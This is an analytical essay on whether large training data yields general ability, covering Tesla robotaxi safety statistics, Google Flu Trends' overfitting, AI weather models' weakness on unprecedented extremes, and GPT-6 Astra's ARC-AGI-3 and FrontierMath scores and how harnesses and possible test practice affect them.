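The 2025 figures can't show that Tesla's early robotaxis were nine times worse than human drivers, or that they were as safe. The cars had safety monitors whose job was to prevent crashes, and nobody knows how many they prevented. Nine crashes is also a small count, which by itself is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate anywhere between one crash per 29,000 miles and one per 122,000.

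The driverless count from 2026 is better evidence. Motorhead emphasises that crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but Tesla's mileage grew faster. The company reported 380,000 driverless miles in late July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), a million on September 3 and nearly two million by the end of that month. Dividing the miles driven in each period by the crashes gives roughly 42,000 miles per crash up to late July, 70,000 in August and 160,000 in September. Late reports could lower the September figure, but so far the rate has improved.

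Tesla claims in its own robotaxi report that nobody was injured in 3.1 million driverless miles to October 18. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. But according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla counts an injury only when the robotaxi made the first contact. The count therefore excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo's injury figures include such crashes.

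A second case is harder to exclude on those grounds. In Dallas in September, a robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later claimed to have sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla may have omitted this case because the injury is only alleged.

Counting both cases would give Tesla two injury crashes, compared with 9.1 expected from human drivers over the same distance. If the benchmark is right, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer only about 0.6% of the time. Tesla had no airbag crashes, compared with 4.1 expected, and such a fleet would also have none 1.7% of the time. These are encouraging results for slow driving on selected streets. Tesla also reports hitting no pedestrian or cyclist, but it expected only 0.52 such collisions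 from human drivers, who would have none over the same distance 59% of the time.

There is less evidence about driving in poor visibility. Only 113,000 of the 3.1 million miles, under 4%, were in rain, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). In one of the Cybercab's first four driverless crashes, the car drove into a large water-filled pothole in a car park, and in another it went over a raised concrete edge, a pavement and a kerb. A car that has to infer depth from images might be prone to such errors. But Waymo's cars have lidar and also drove into floods, so the sensors may not be the reason.

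On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted that the company hadn't said whether this included supervised driving. Tesla's public counter of driverless miles stood at about 3.6 million on October 25, after gaining roughly half a million in a week. Weekly driverless mileage would have had to grow by about 25% every week for the counter to reach 10 million by December 2, so the announced total probably includes supervised miles. It shouldn't be used to calculate a driverless crash rate until Tesla explains what it includes.

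### Is more driving data enough?

Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of training data, according to Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026). The fleet has now reached that total, but more of the same driving data is evidently not enough. In October, Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the main obstacles to expanding the robotaxi service were still technological, though he thought they might become mainly regulatory in the first half of 2027, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). He also said that all-night service depends on the next version of the software, which Tesla says has about ten times as many parameters (adjustable settings) as earlier versions.

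The fleet should by now have encountered almost every kind of rare situation. The chance that 10 billion miles contain no example of a once-in-a-billion-mile event is about one in 22,000, by the earlier formula for missing training data. But a situation helps with training only if a car records it, Tesla's engineers select the clip, and the clip shows what the car should have done. If that happens 10% of the time, the chance that the training data contain no useful example rises to 37%, and if it happens 1% of the time, the chance is 90%.

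The 10 billion miles are also an odd measure of how much human driving the network can copy, because FSD was driving and the data contain a human example mainly when the owner took over. Miles that people drive themselves are a better source of examples, and Tesla's American customers drive more than 30 billion of them a year. The FSD miles are useful for finding mistakes, but when a nervous owner takes over early, the data don't show whether the software would have made one.

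Waymo has driven nearly 90 times as far without a driver as Tesla's robotaxis had by mid-October, and on more kinds of road. That counts against the idea that the company with the most miles of driving data must win. The comparison doesn't show how much of Waymo's lead comes from lidar, maps, cautious engineering or an earlier start. It also doesn't show that Tesla's approach has reached its limit. Tesla's camera-based system now carries passengers in six cities with nobody at the wheel, which sceptics of cameras had reason to doubt would happen.

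A fair test of data volume would keep everything else fixed. Engineers would train the same network on one, three and ten billion miles, then run each version on the same streets and count how often a person had to step in. A separate trial could add lidar and leave the data unchanged.

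## Forecasting flu and weather from large data sets

Weather researchers have run the kind of controlled test of training data that driving needs. They removed the strongest tropical cyclones from the data and retrained the same network. The retrained network could not forecast such storms, although its everyday forecasts were as good as before. Google Flu Trends, an older system, also made predictions without a theory of what it was predicting, and its failure is easier to trace.

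### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week what share of doctors' visits are for flu-like illness, but the figures come out one to two weeks after the visits. Google's engineers wanted to estimate the current share within about a day, using people's Google searches.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, counted how often Americans made each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week from 2003. For every search, they fitted the line

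$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *P* is the share of doctors' visits that were for flu-like illness and *Q* is that search's share of all searches in the region. They did this in nine regions, which made 450 million fitted models. A program then ranked the searches by how closely their estimates followed the CDC's figures in weeks left out of the fitting. The engineers added up the best searches and stopped at 45, because the combined estimate was most accurate there. The selection used no medical knowledge at all.

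On 42 later weeks of data, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. Correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together, so estimates that were always double the CDC's figures would still have a correlation of 1.

### Why the flu estimates failed

Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training data along with the real pattern. The danger grows with the number of candidates, and Google had 50 million searches to match against only 1,152 weekly figures. Those figures were far from independent, because flu rises and falls smoothly and the regions share the same winters. Suppose they held only as much information as 12 independent observations. A search with no connection to flu would then have about one chance in 30,000 of reaching a correlation of 0.9 by luck, and the expected number of lucky searches would be

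$$50{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{30{,}000} \approx 1{,}700.$$

Checking the searches on held-out weeks and in all nine regions removes many coincidences of this kind, but not searches that rise every winter. "High school basketball" was among the top 100 because its season coincides with the flu season in every region each year, and "oscar nominations" came 81st. All 45 searches in the final model concerned illness, but people also look up coughs and cold remedies in winters with little flu. The system was partly detecting winter rather than flu, and testing it on another ordinary winter could not reveal that.

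The original version of Google Flu Trends completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual flu season.

Google's engineers revised the system that year, and it later began to err in the other direction. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season and, at one point the following winter, more than double the CDC's figure.

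The most likely reason is that people's searches changed while their health did not. Google reported in 2011 that its search engine had begun to suggest further searches, and in 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Someone who typed "flu" might then click on a suggested search about treatments. If each ill person makes two flu searches instead of one, a system that counts searches will report far more flu. Searches for treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold closely followed the system's errors. Outsiders couldn't confirm this explanation because Google never published the 45 search terms.

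Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that worried but healthy people might inflate the estimates during an epidemic. Alarming news coverage probably contributed in early 2013, but it can't explain two years of overestimates.

A much simpler method, projecting forward from the CDC's own late reports and the usual seasonal pattern, would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points of doctors' visits, against 0.49 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed in *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, that the problems of Google Flu Trends are not inherent to large data sets, and later results in weather forecasting support this.

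### Predicting the next state of the atmosphere

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move between them. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs the program that many researchers consider the best of this kind. A machine-learned forecaster uses a neural network instead of these equations. Its developers give the network the state of the atmosphere at one moment and adjust the network until its output matches the state a few hours later.

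FourCastNet, an early model from the chipmaker Nvidia, works in steps of six hours:

$$x_{t+6\text{h}} = M_\theta(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state of the atmosphere at time *t* and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable settings. To forecast five days ahead, the program feeds each output back in as the next input, 20 times over. Any error goes back in too. But each step is cheap, and a trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based program, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

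The training data come from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather. FourCastNet was trained on about 54,000 states from 1979 to 2015, spaced six hours apart. Each state has 20 quantities at about a million points, so the network must predict about 20 million numbers at every step. A chance match is much less likely across that many numbers than across 1,152 flu figures. Forecasting the weather also doesn't change it, whereas Google's own changes altered how people searched.

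These systems still depend partly on theory. The European Centre builds ERA5 by combining past observations with a physics-based model, which fills in conditions where nobody measured them. Most machine-learned forecasters also need a physics-based program to work out the starting state of the atmosphere.

### Many forecasts instead of one

Developers trained the first of these networks to minimise squared error, so the networks tend to average the possible futures, as the simplest driving network does at the parked van. If a storm could pass north or south of an island, the average is a weak storm spread over both paths.

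Forecasters avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible future. In a physics-based ensemble, each run starts from slightly different conditions. Google's GenCast starts from random noise and refines it into a possible next state. FGN, the newer model behind Google's WeatherNext 2 service, combines four separately trained networks and adds learned random variations to each.

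A common way to score an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For *M* forecasts $x_i$ and an observed value *y*, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j} |x_i - x_j|.$$

The first term is the average error. The second rewards spread, so an ensemble isn't penalized for covering several real possibilities. Lower scores are better.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) used this score to compare Google's models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, FGN's score was 25% better than the ensemble's and GenCast's was 17% better. Both models scored better than the ensemble at every lead time from 12 hours to five days. Weather services normally apply a statistical correction to the raw output of a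 physics-based model, and a standard one improved the European Centre's score by 14%, which removes much of GenCast's advantage but not FGN's.

The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored 15-day forecasts by the probability they gave to the places where each storm went. FGN beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast beat it on 78%. But both Google models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference values. The study included only known cyclones, so it doesn't show how often each system would predict a storm that never forms.

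In other comparisons, the learned models have done worse. Chalumeau and colleagues cite one in which an American physics-based ensemble forecast cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles tested. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese model, forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the rare typhoons that turn suddenly. Weather services have nonetheless begun to rely on machine learning, and the European Centre put its own machine-learned ensemble into operation in 2025.

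### Removing the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested whether a network can learn about very strong cyclones from weaker ones. Meteorologists rank these storms from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every atmospheric state in which tropical pressure fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every storm of Category 3 or above. These states made up a quarter of the training data.

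A network might do worse simply because it had less data. To rule this out, the researchers trained another version on a data set of the same size, made by removing only states without strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting settings, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

The networks that had strong storms in their training data forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong storms failed, forecasting pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals when the real storms fell below 970. When the researchers started a forecast from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken.

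This would not have been visible in the usual scores, because all the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of strong ones. A weather service that chose between them by average error could easily have picked the version that fails on the most destructive storms.

The missing training examples explain the failed version's forecasts better than a lack of learned physics does. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inwards balances the forces that push it outwards. The network with the full training data also broke this rule near the storm's centre, yet it still forecast strong storms. The experiment covers one kind of event and one fairly old model, since training 25 networks was expensive. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the weakness because they learn in the same way, but this has not been proved.

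### Record heat, cold and wind

Researchers can test AI forecasting models on record-breaking weather without retraining them. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a point on land broke the record for that calendar month since 1979. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can produce thousands of heat records.

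They compared Google's GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European Centre's single high-resolution forecast, HRES. Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short the more a record exceeded the old one, as though they were capped near the maximum in their training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

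Selecting only days with record heat favours a model that always forecasts too much heat. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted false alarms, and HRES still did better.

Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because GraphCast and the others forecast an average of the possible futures, whereas HRES follows one possible future, which may well contain an extreme. They are right about the number of records. Suppose 38°C and 42°C are equally likely and the old record is 41°C. The average forecast, 40°C, never predicts a record, but a single run predicts a record half the time.

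Averaging doesn't explain the larger errors, however. Suppose half the runs forecast 38°C, half forecast 42°C, and 42°C occurs. The average of the runs is 2 degrees too low. A run picked at random is also 2 degrees too low on average, and its root-mean-square error is larger, at 2.8 degrees. HRES must have had some other advantage on record days, such as its finer grid or a tendency to forecast high temperatures.

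Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the dispute. When Wessel and colleagues did this, they found the opposite result for heat. They scored the forecast probabilities of a record with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not).

| Forecast of record heat on land, 2022 | Brier score three days ahead, compared with physics-based ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
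|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% better | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% better | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% better | 9–17% |

In the July 2022 heatwave, for example, every run in the physics-based ensemble forecast too low a peak for London twelve hours ahead, while GenCast still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual peak.

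These figures depend on which weather data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's estimate of each day's weather, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When checked against ERA5, Google's models and the physics-based ensemble scored much closer to each other, and the physics-based ensemble did better on some measures. Google's models again beat the physics-based ensemble when checked against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. FGN's Brier score for station records was 10% better three days ahead, but about half of those records were still hotter than anything in the Google ensembles.

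In May 2026 Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they suspected AI ensembles would have similar trouble with extremes. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Engelke said that "for the most extreme and potentially high-impact events, physics-based models remain indispensable". The October results show that his claim is too broad for record heat. But those results are from a single year and do not cover cold or wind, and Google's models still make the strongest cyclones too weak. A weather service would be unwise to switch off its physics-based model on this evidence.

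### Learning from other regions

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean at a time. A network trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, many to well below 970 hectopascals. It matched the fully trained network on 3 of 13 storms. A network trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better on Atlantic storms than the one trained without any strong tropical storms.

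This surprised the researchers, because the network could have inferred each storm's location from its inputs and learned separate rules for each ocean. Training on different kinds of storm did not help in the same way. With every strong tropical cyclone removed, the training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but those storms draw their energy from a different source and have different wind patterns.

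The extreme rainfall in Dubai in 2024 had no local precedent, but GraphCast predicted it well. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model may be able to predict a new event that resembles past extremes elsewhere.

This probably explains part of the disagreement over extremes. A temperature that breaks London's record would be unremarkable in Seville, so global training data include plenty of similar conditions. The cyclone experiment removed strong tropical storms everywhere, which left the network nothing comparable to learn from. Forecasting an extreme depends on whether the training data contain weather that works in the same way, which local records don't reliably show.

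Developers could supply the missing examples by running a physics-based model until it produces storms stronger than any on record, then training the network on them. Sun and colleagues consider this promising but untested at full scale. The network would then be learning about unprecedented storms from the physics model's equations.

### What "human level" could mean for a forecaster

No unaided person could predict the temperature at a million points days ahead. Machine-learned forecasters far exceed human ability at this task, but physics-based programs did so long before them, and nobody calls either kind of program generally intelligent.

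None of these studies made the more demanding comparison with professional meteorologists. Meteorologists work from computer forecasts and adjust them, so their unaided skill is also hard to judge.

The physics-based model is probably the best available stand-in for human understanding. People worked out its main equations from general laws of motion and heat, which hold for a storm of any strength, so it can produce a cyclone worse than any on record. It is remarkable that the learned models, which contain none of those laws, now beat it on average and, by most measures, on record heat. They do worst on events unlike any in the past, which the physics-based model still predicts better.

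Few individuals could forecast an unprecedented cyclone either, but a competent meteorologist who had seen only weak storms would know that stronger ones were possible and would distrust a forecast that had never been tested on them. The network's forecasts came with no such warning. For Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, the networks trained without strong cyclones produced 255 forecasts from varied starting conditions, and all of them predicted a far weaker storm. Differences between the forecasts in an ensemble are meant to show how uncertain the prediction is. These forecasts agreed because the networks had all been trained without strong cyclones, much as several Waymo cars with the same software drove into the same closed lanes.

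## GPT-6 Astra on a test of learning new tasks

Machine-learned forecasters got their skill from decades of weather records, and they did worst in conditions unlike any in those records. François Chollet had already argued more generally, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), that developers with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can't cope with anything else. We can therefore infer little about a system's intelligence from a high score until we know what training data and built-in knowledge produced it.

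Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills, with more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has met before. His full formula is technical, but *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simplified form, which amounts to

$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{speed of acquiring new skills}}{\text{experience} + \text{knowledge} + \text{built-in structure}}.$$

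Suppose two players who know equally little about cards reach the same standard at a new game, one after 5 hands and the other after 5,000. They now have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by this measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word.

### From puzzles to games

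Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), but the best models now score 98.5%.

A system can learn to solve many of these puzzles with fairly little computing power. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a very small neural network trained only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training and testing together took just over four hours on one chip. It solved about 17% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format.

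The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes that large language models have also had a lot of practice at such puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. ARC uses the same numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the correct ones.

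The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make this harder. It replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

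The foundation made 135 games and published 25 of them. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should be of limited use.

In the game code-named tu93, the player moves through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to press keys to find out what they do, then work out which shapes are dangerous and what completes the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the language model that OpenAI launched in September 2026, played the game in a special set-up where it could write and run code. Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared Astra's predictions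 with what appeared on the screen, which could reveal where Astra had misunderstood the game.

### How people set the standard

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, mostly in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It gave them no instructions for the games and paid them a fee plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

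That is all the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. An individual would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and *a* is the number the AI took, then the AI's score for that level is

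$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An AI that needs twice as many actions as people do to finish a level scores 25% on it, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An unfinished level scores zero, and fast play on other levels cannot make up for it. The final score is the average over all games.

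*h* leaves out everyone who failed the level, so it describes a typical successful player, who is better than a typical tester. Low totals are also hard to interpret. A model could score 0.5% on the 55 test games by playing the first level of four games as well as people do and completing nothing else.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best model scored 0.50% at the March launch, according to the foundation's revised figures. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* gives the original best score as 0.37%.

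| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% | Standard |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

Opus 5 might have scored even higher at another level of reasoning effort, but the foundation had time to test only one (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

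Astra's two scores come from the same games but different harnesses. A harness is the software around a language model in a test, and it controls what the model sees, remembers and may do. Language models of this kind write out private reasoning before they act. In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

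OpenAI reran the public games with two changes. Its own harness kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls "compaction". Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The foundation now tests models with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model loses its hidden reasoning after every move and carries forward only the notes it has written. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning and can use its developer's system for summarising long conversations.

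The notebook is evidently a serious handicap. Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Standard scores are also erratic, with 35.2% at no effort but only 17.5% at low effort. They probably depend heavily on how well Astra happened to take notes.

The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies' models because every model gets the same minimal set-up. The Decoder reports that the foundation gave this reason for its approach in July. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what customers can get from Astra and is closer to the conditions of the human tests, since the testers kept their memories between moves. However, outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning.

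Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's top score relied on software unavailable to its rivals. This is a fair objection to ranking Astra against other models by its 99.9% score, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gave Astra hints. OpenAI also uses the two software features at issue in ChatGPT, and they contain no strategies for these games.

A harness can contain such strategies. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University after they had studied some of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats this as evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, and it excludes them from the official results.

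Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. With OpenAI's features on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden ones. Astra did much better than Sol in both comparisons.

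Other models have since reached similar scores. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* runs to November 20, 2026 and lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It doesn't include the harness, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these are probably Provider Adapter scores.

### What a near-perfect score means

OpenAI describes the test as saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum for it to measure progress. The November results support this for the leading models, at least with the Provider Adapter. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model with which artificial general intelligence arrived.

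ARC Prize agrees that Astra has passed human level by the test's own measure. In one Provider Adapter run, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected AI to solve the games eventually but to need far more exploration than people. Instead, once Astra figured out how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better.

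But the foundation says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people do. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra still scored less than two-thirds of the marks.

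The score also covers only part of Chollet's measure. His denominator includes everything a system knew and experienced before it met the task, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game, so neither Astra's huge training data nor the computing it does between moves lowers its score. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 in computing, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. AI Impacts' definition of human-level performance requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, so this result would not yet meet it.

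Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected to how quickly people drew conclusions from the score. On September 6, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right, since Huang hadn't said what he meant by AGI.

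Forrester also criticises Marcus, who wants clear definitions, for not sticking to the definition of AGI he had helped to write. In this argument, Marcus instead used a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests for superintelligence.

A forum post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying that Astra appears to be "a genuine advance" and that he feels vindicated by how it works. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, made of symbols and rules, as well as patterns learned from data. Astra's notes contained something like this. In one game, it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms in its own shorthand and listed, in order, which to extend and which to retract. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra.

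### A mathematics test that rose almost as fast

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%, as Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* reports.

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, had meanwhile released a corrected version in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The two percentages are therefore hard to compare exactly, but the corrections can't explain the rise. At launch, 5% meant two or three problems. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

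Training affects the meaning of a FrontierMath score differently from that of an ARC-AGI-3 score. Computers can check many mathematical answers automatically, so developers can train a model on vast numbers of problems and reward it for correct solutions. If the model then solves hard new problems, it has become better at mathematics, and a mathematician who wants help has no reason to mind that it was trained this way. FrontierMath was not designed to limit how much practice a model has had.

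ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test how a system handles tasks it hasn't prepared for. A model that has practised on a million similar games may score the same as one that has never seen such a game, but only the second model's score is good evidence of how it handles new tasks.

### General learning or practice for the test?

Practice could help a great deal even though the test games are hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that the games draw on 1,000 basic mechanics, such as doors that open when something touches a switch. If a developer generates 10,000 practice games, each built around one mechanic chosen at random, the chance that a particular mechanic never appears is about $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000. Practice would then have covered almost all the mechanics in the hidden games, though the games would combine them in new ways.

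A developer could easily do this, because the format has been public since a preview in July 2025 and a program can detect when a player has won. The foundation rejects games that are too similar to one another or to existing video games, but it can't compare them with a company's private practice games. Only OpenAI knows how many such games Astra trained on, if any.

Results on the older puzzles also give reason for caution. In the ARC Prize table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Several other models show a similar drop, though some of these models may have lacked the memory features that helped Astra. Even so, a model can evidently do very well on one test of novelty and very poorly on the next.

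There is also good evidence that Astra was learning. It can't have memorised the hidden games unless they leaked. It had to discover the rules of each one while playing, and it did so in fewer moves than a typical successful person. Practice on similar games may have made this easier, but people who play many games also pick up new ones faster, and we still call that learning. The ability also extends beyond ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI points to a player's demonstration in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed a random challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended, although that data could have included the game's predecessor.

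Astra probably does learn new games quickly, but it is unclear how far this ability extends beyond games of this type. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a similar doubt about Chollet's whole approach, since a test built from one class of puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

More games in the same format would not settle the matter. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number people take leaves its ability to adapt unresolved, because the comparison doesn't directly test whether the system changes its reasoning when the task or the evidence changes. Testers could change one rule halfway through a game without telling the player. A player who understands the game should soon notice that a prediction has failed and revise only that rule,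 while one who relies on familiar patterns might carry on as before or have to start again.

A developer could get a clearer answer by copying the cyclone experiment: train one version of a model with interactive puzzle games in its data and another with the same amount of other material, then test both on ARC-AGI-3. If the second version did nearly as well, the ability would have come from general training. If it did far worse, as the network trained without strong storms did, the high score would depend on practice with similar games. Developers could use a smaller model to save money, but no one has published such a result for Astra.

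Outsiders can at least test the same models on very different tasks. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes results that the testing company Artificial Analysis published on November 25, 2026, for nine language models controlling a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practiced a task five times and could save instructions for itself. It then faced the task in rooms with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra got 46.1. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 33.1, although it had scored 96.37% on ARC-AGI-3.

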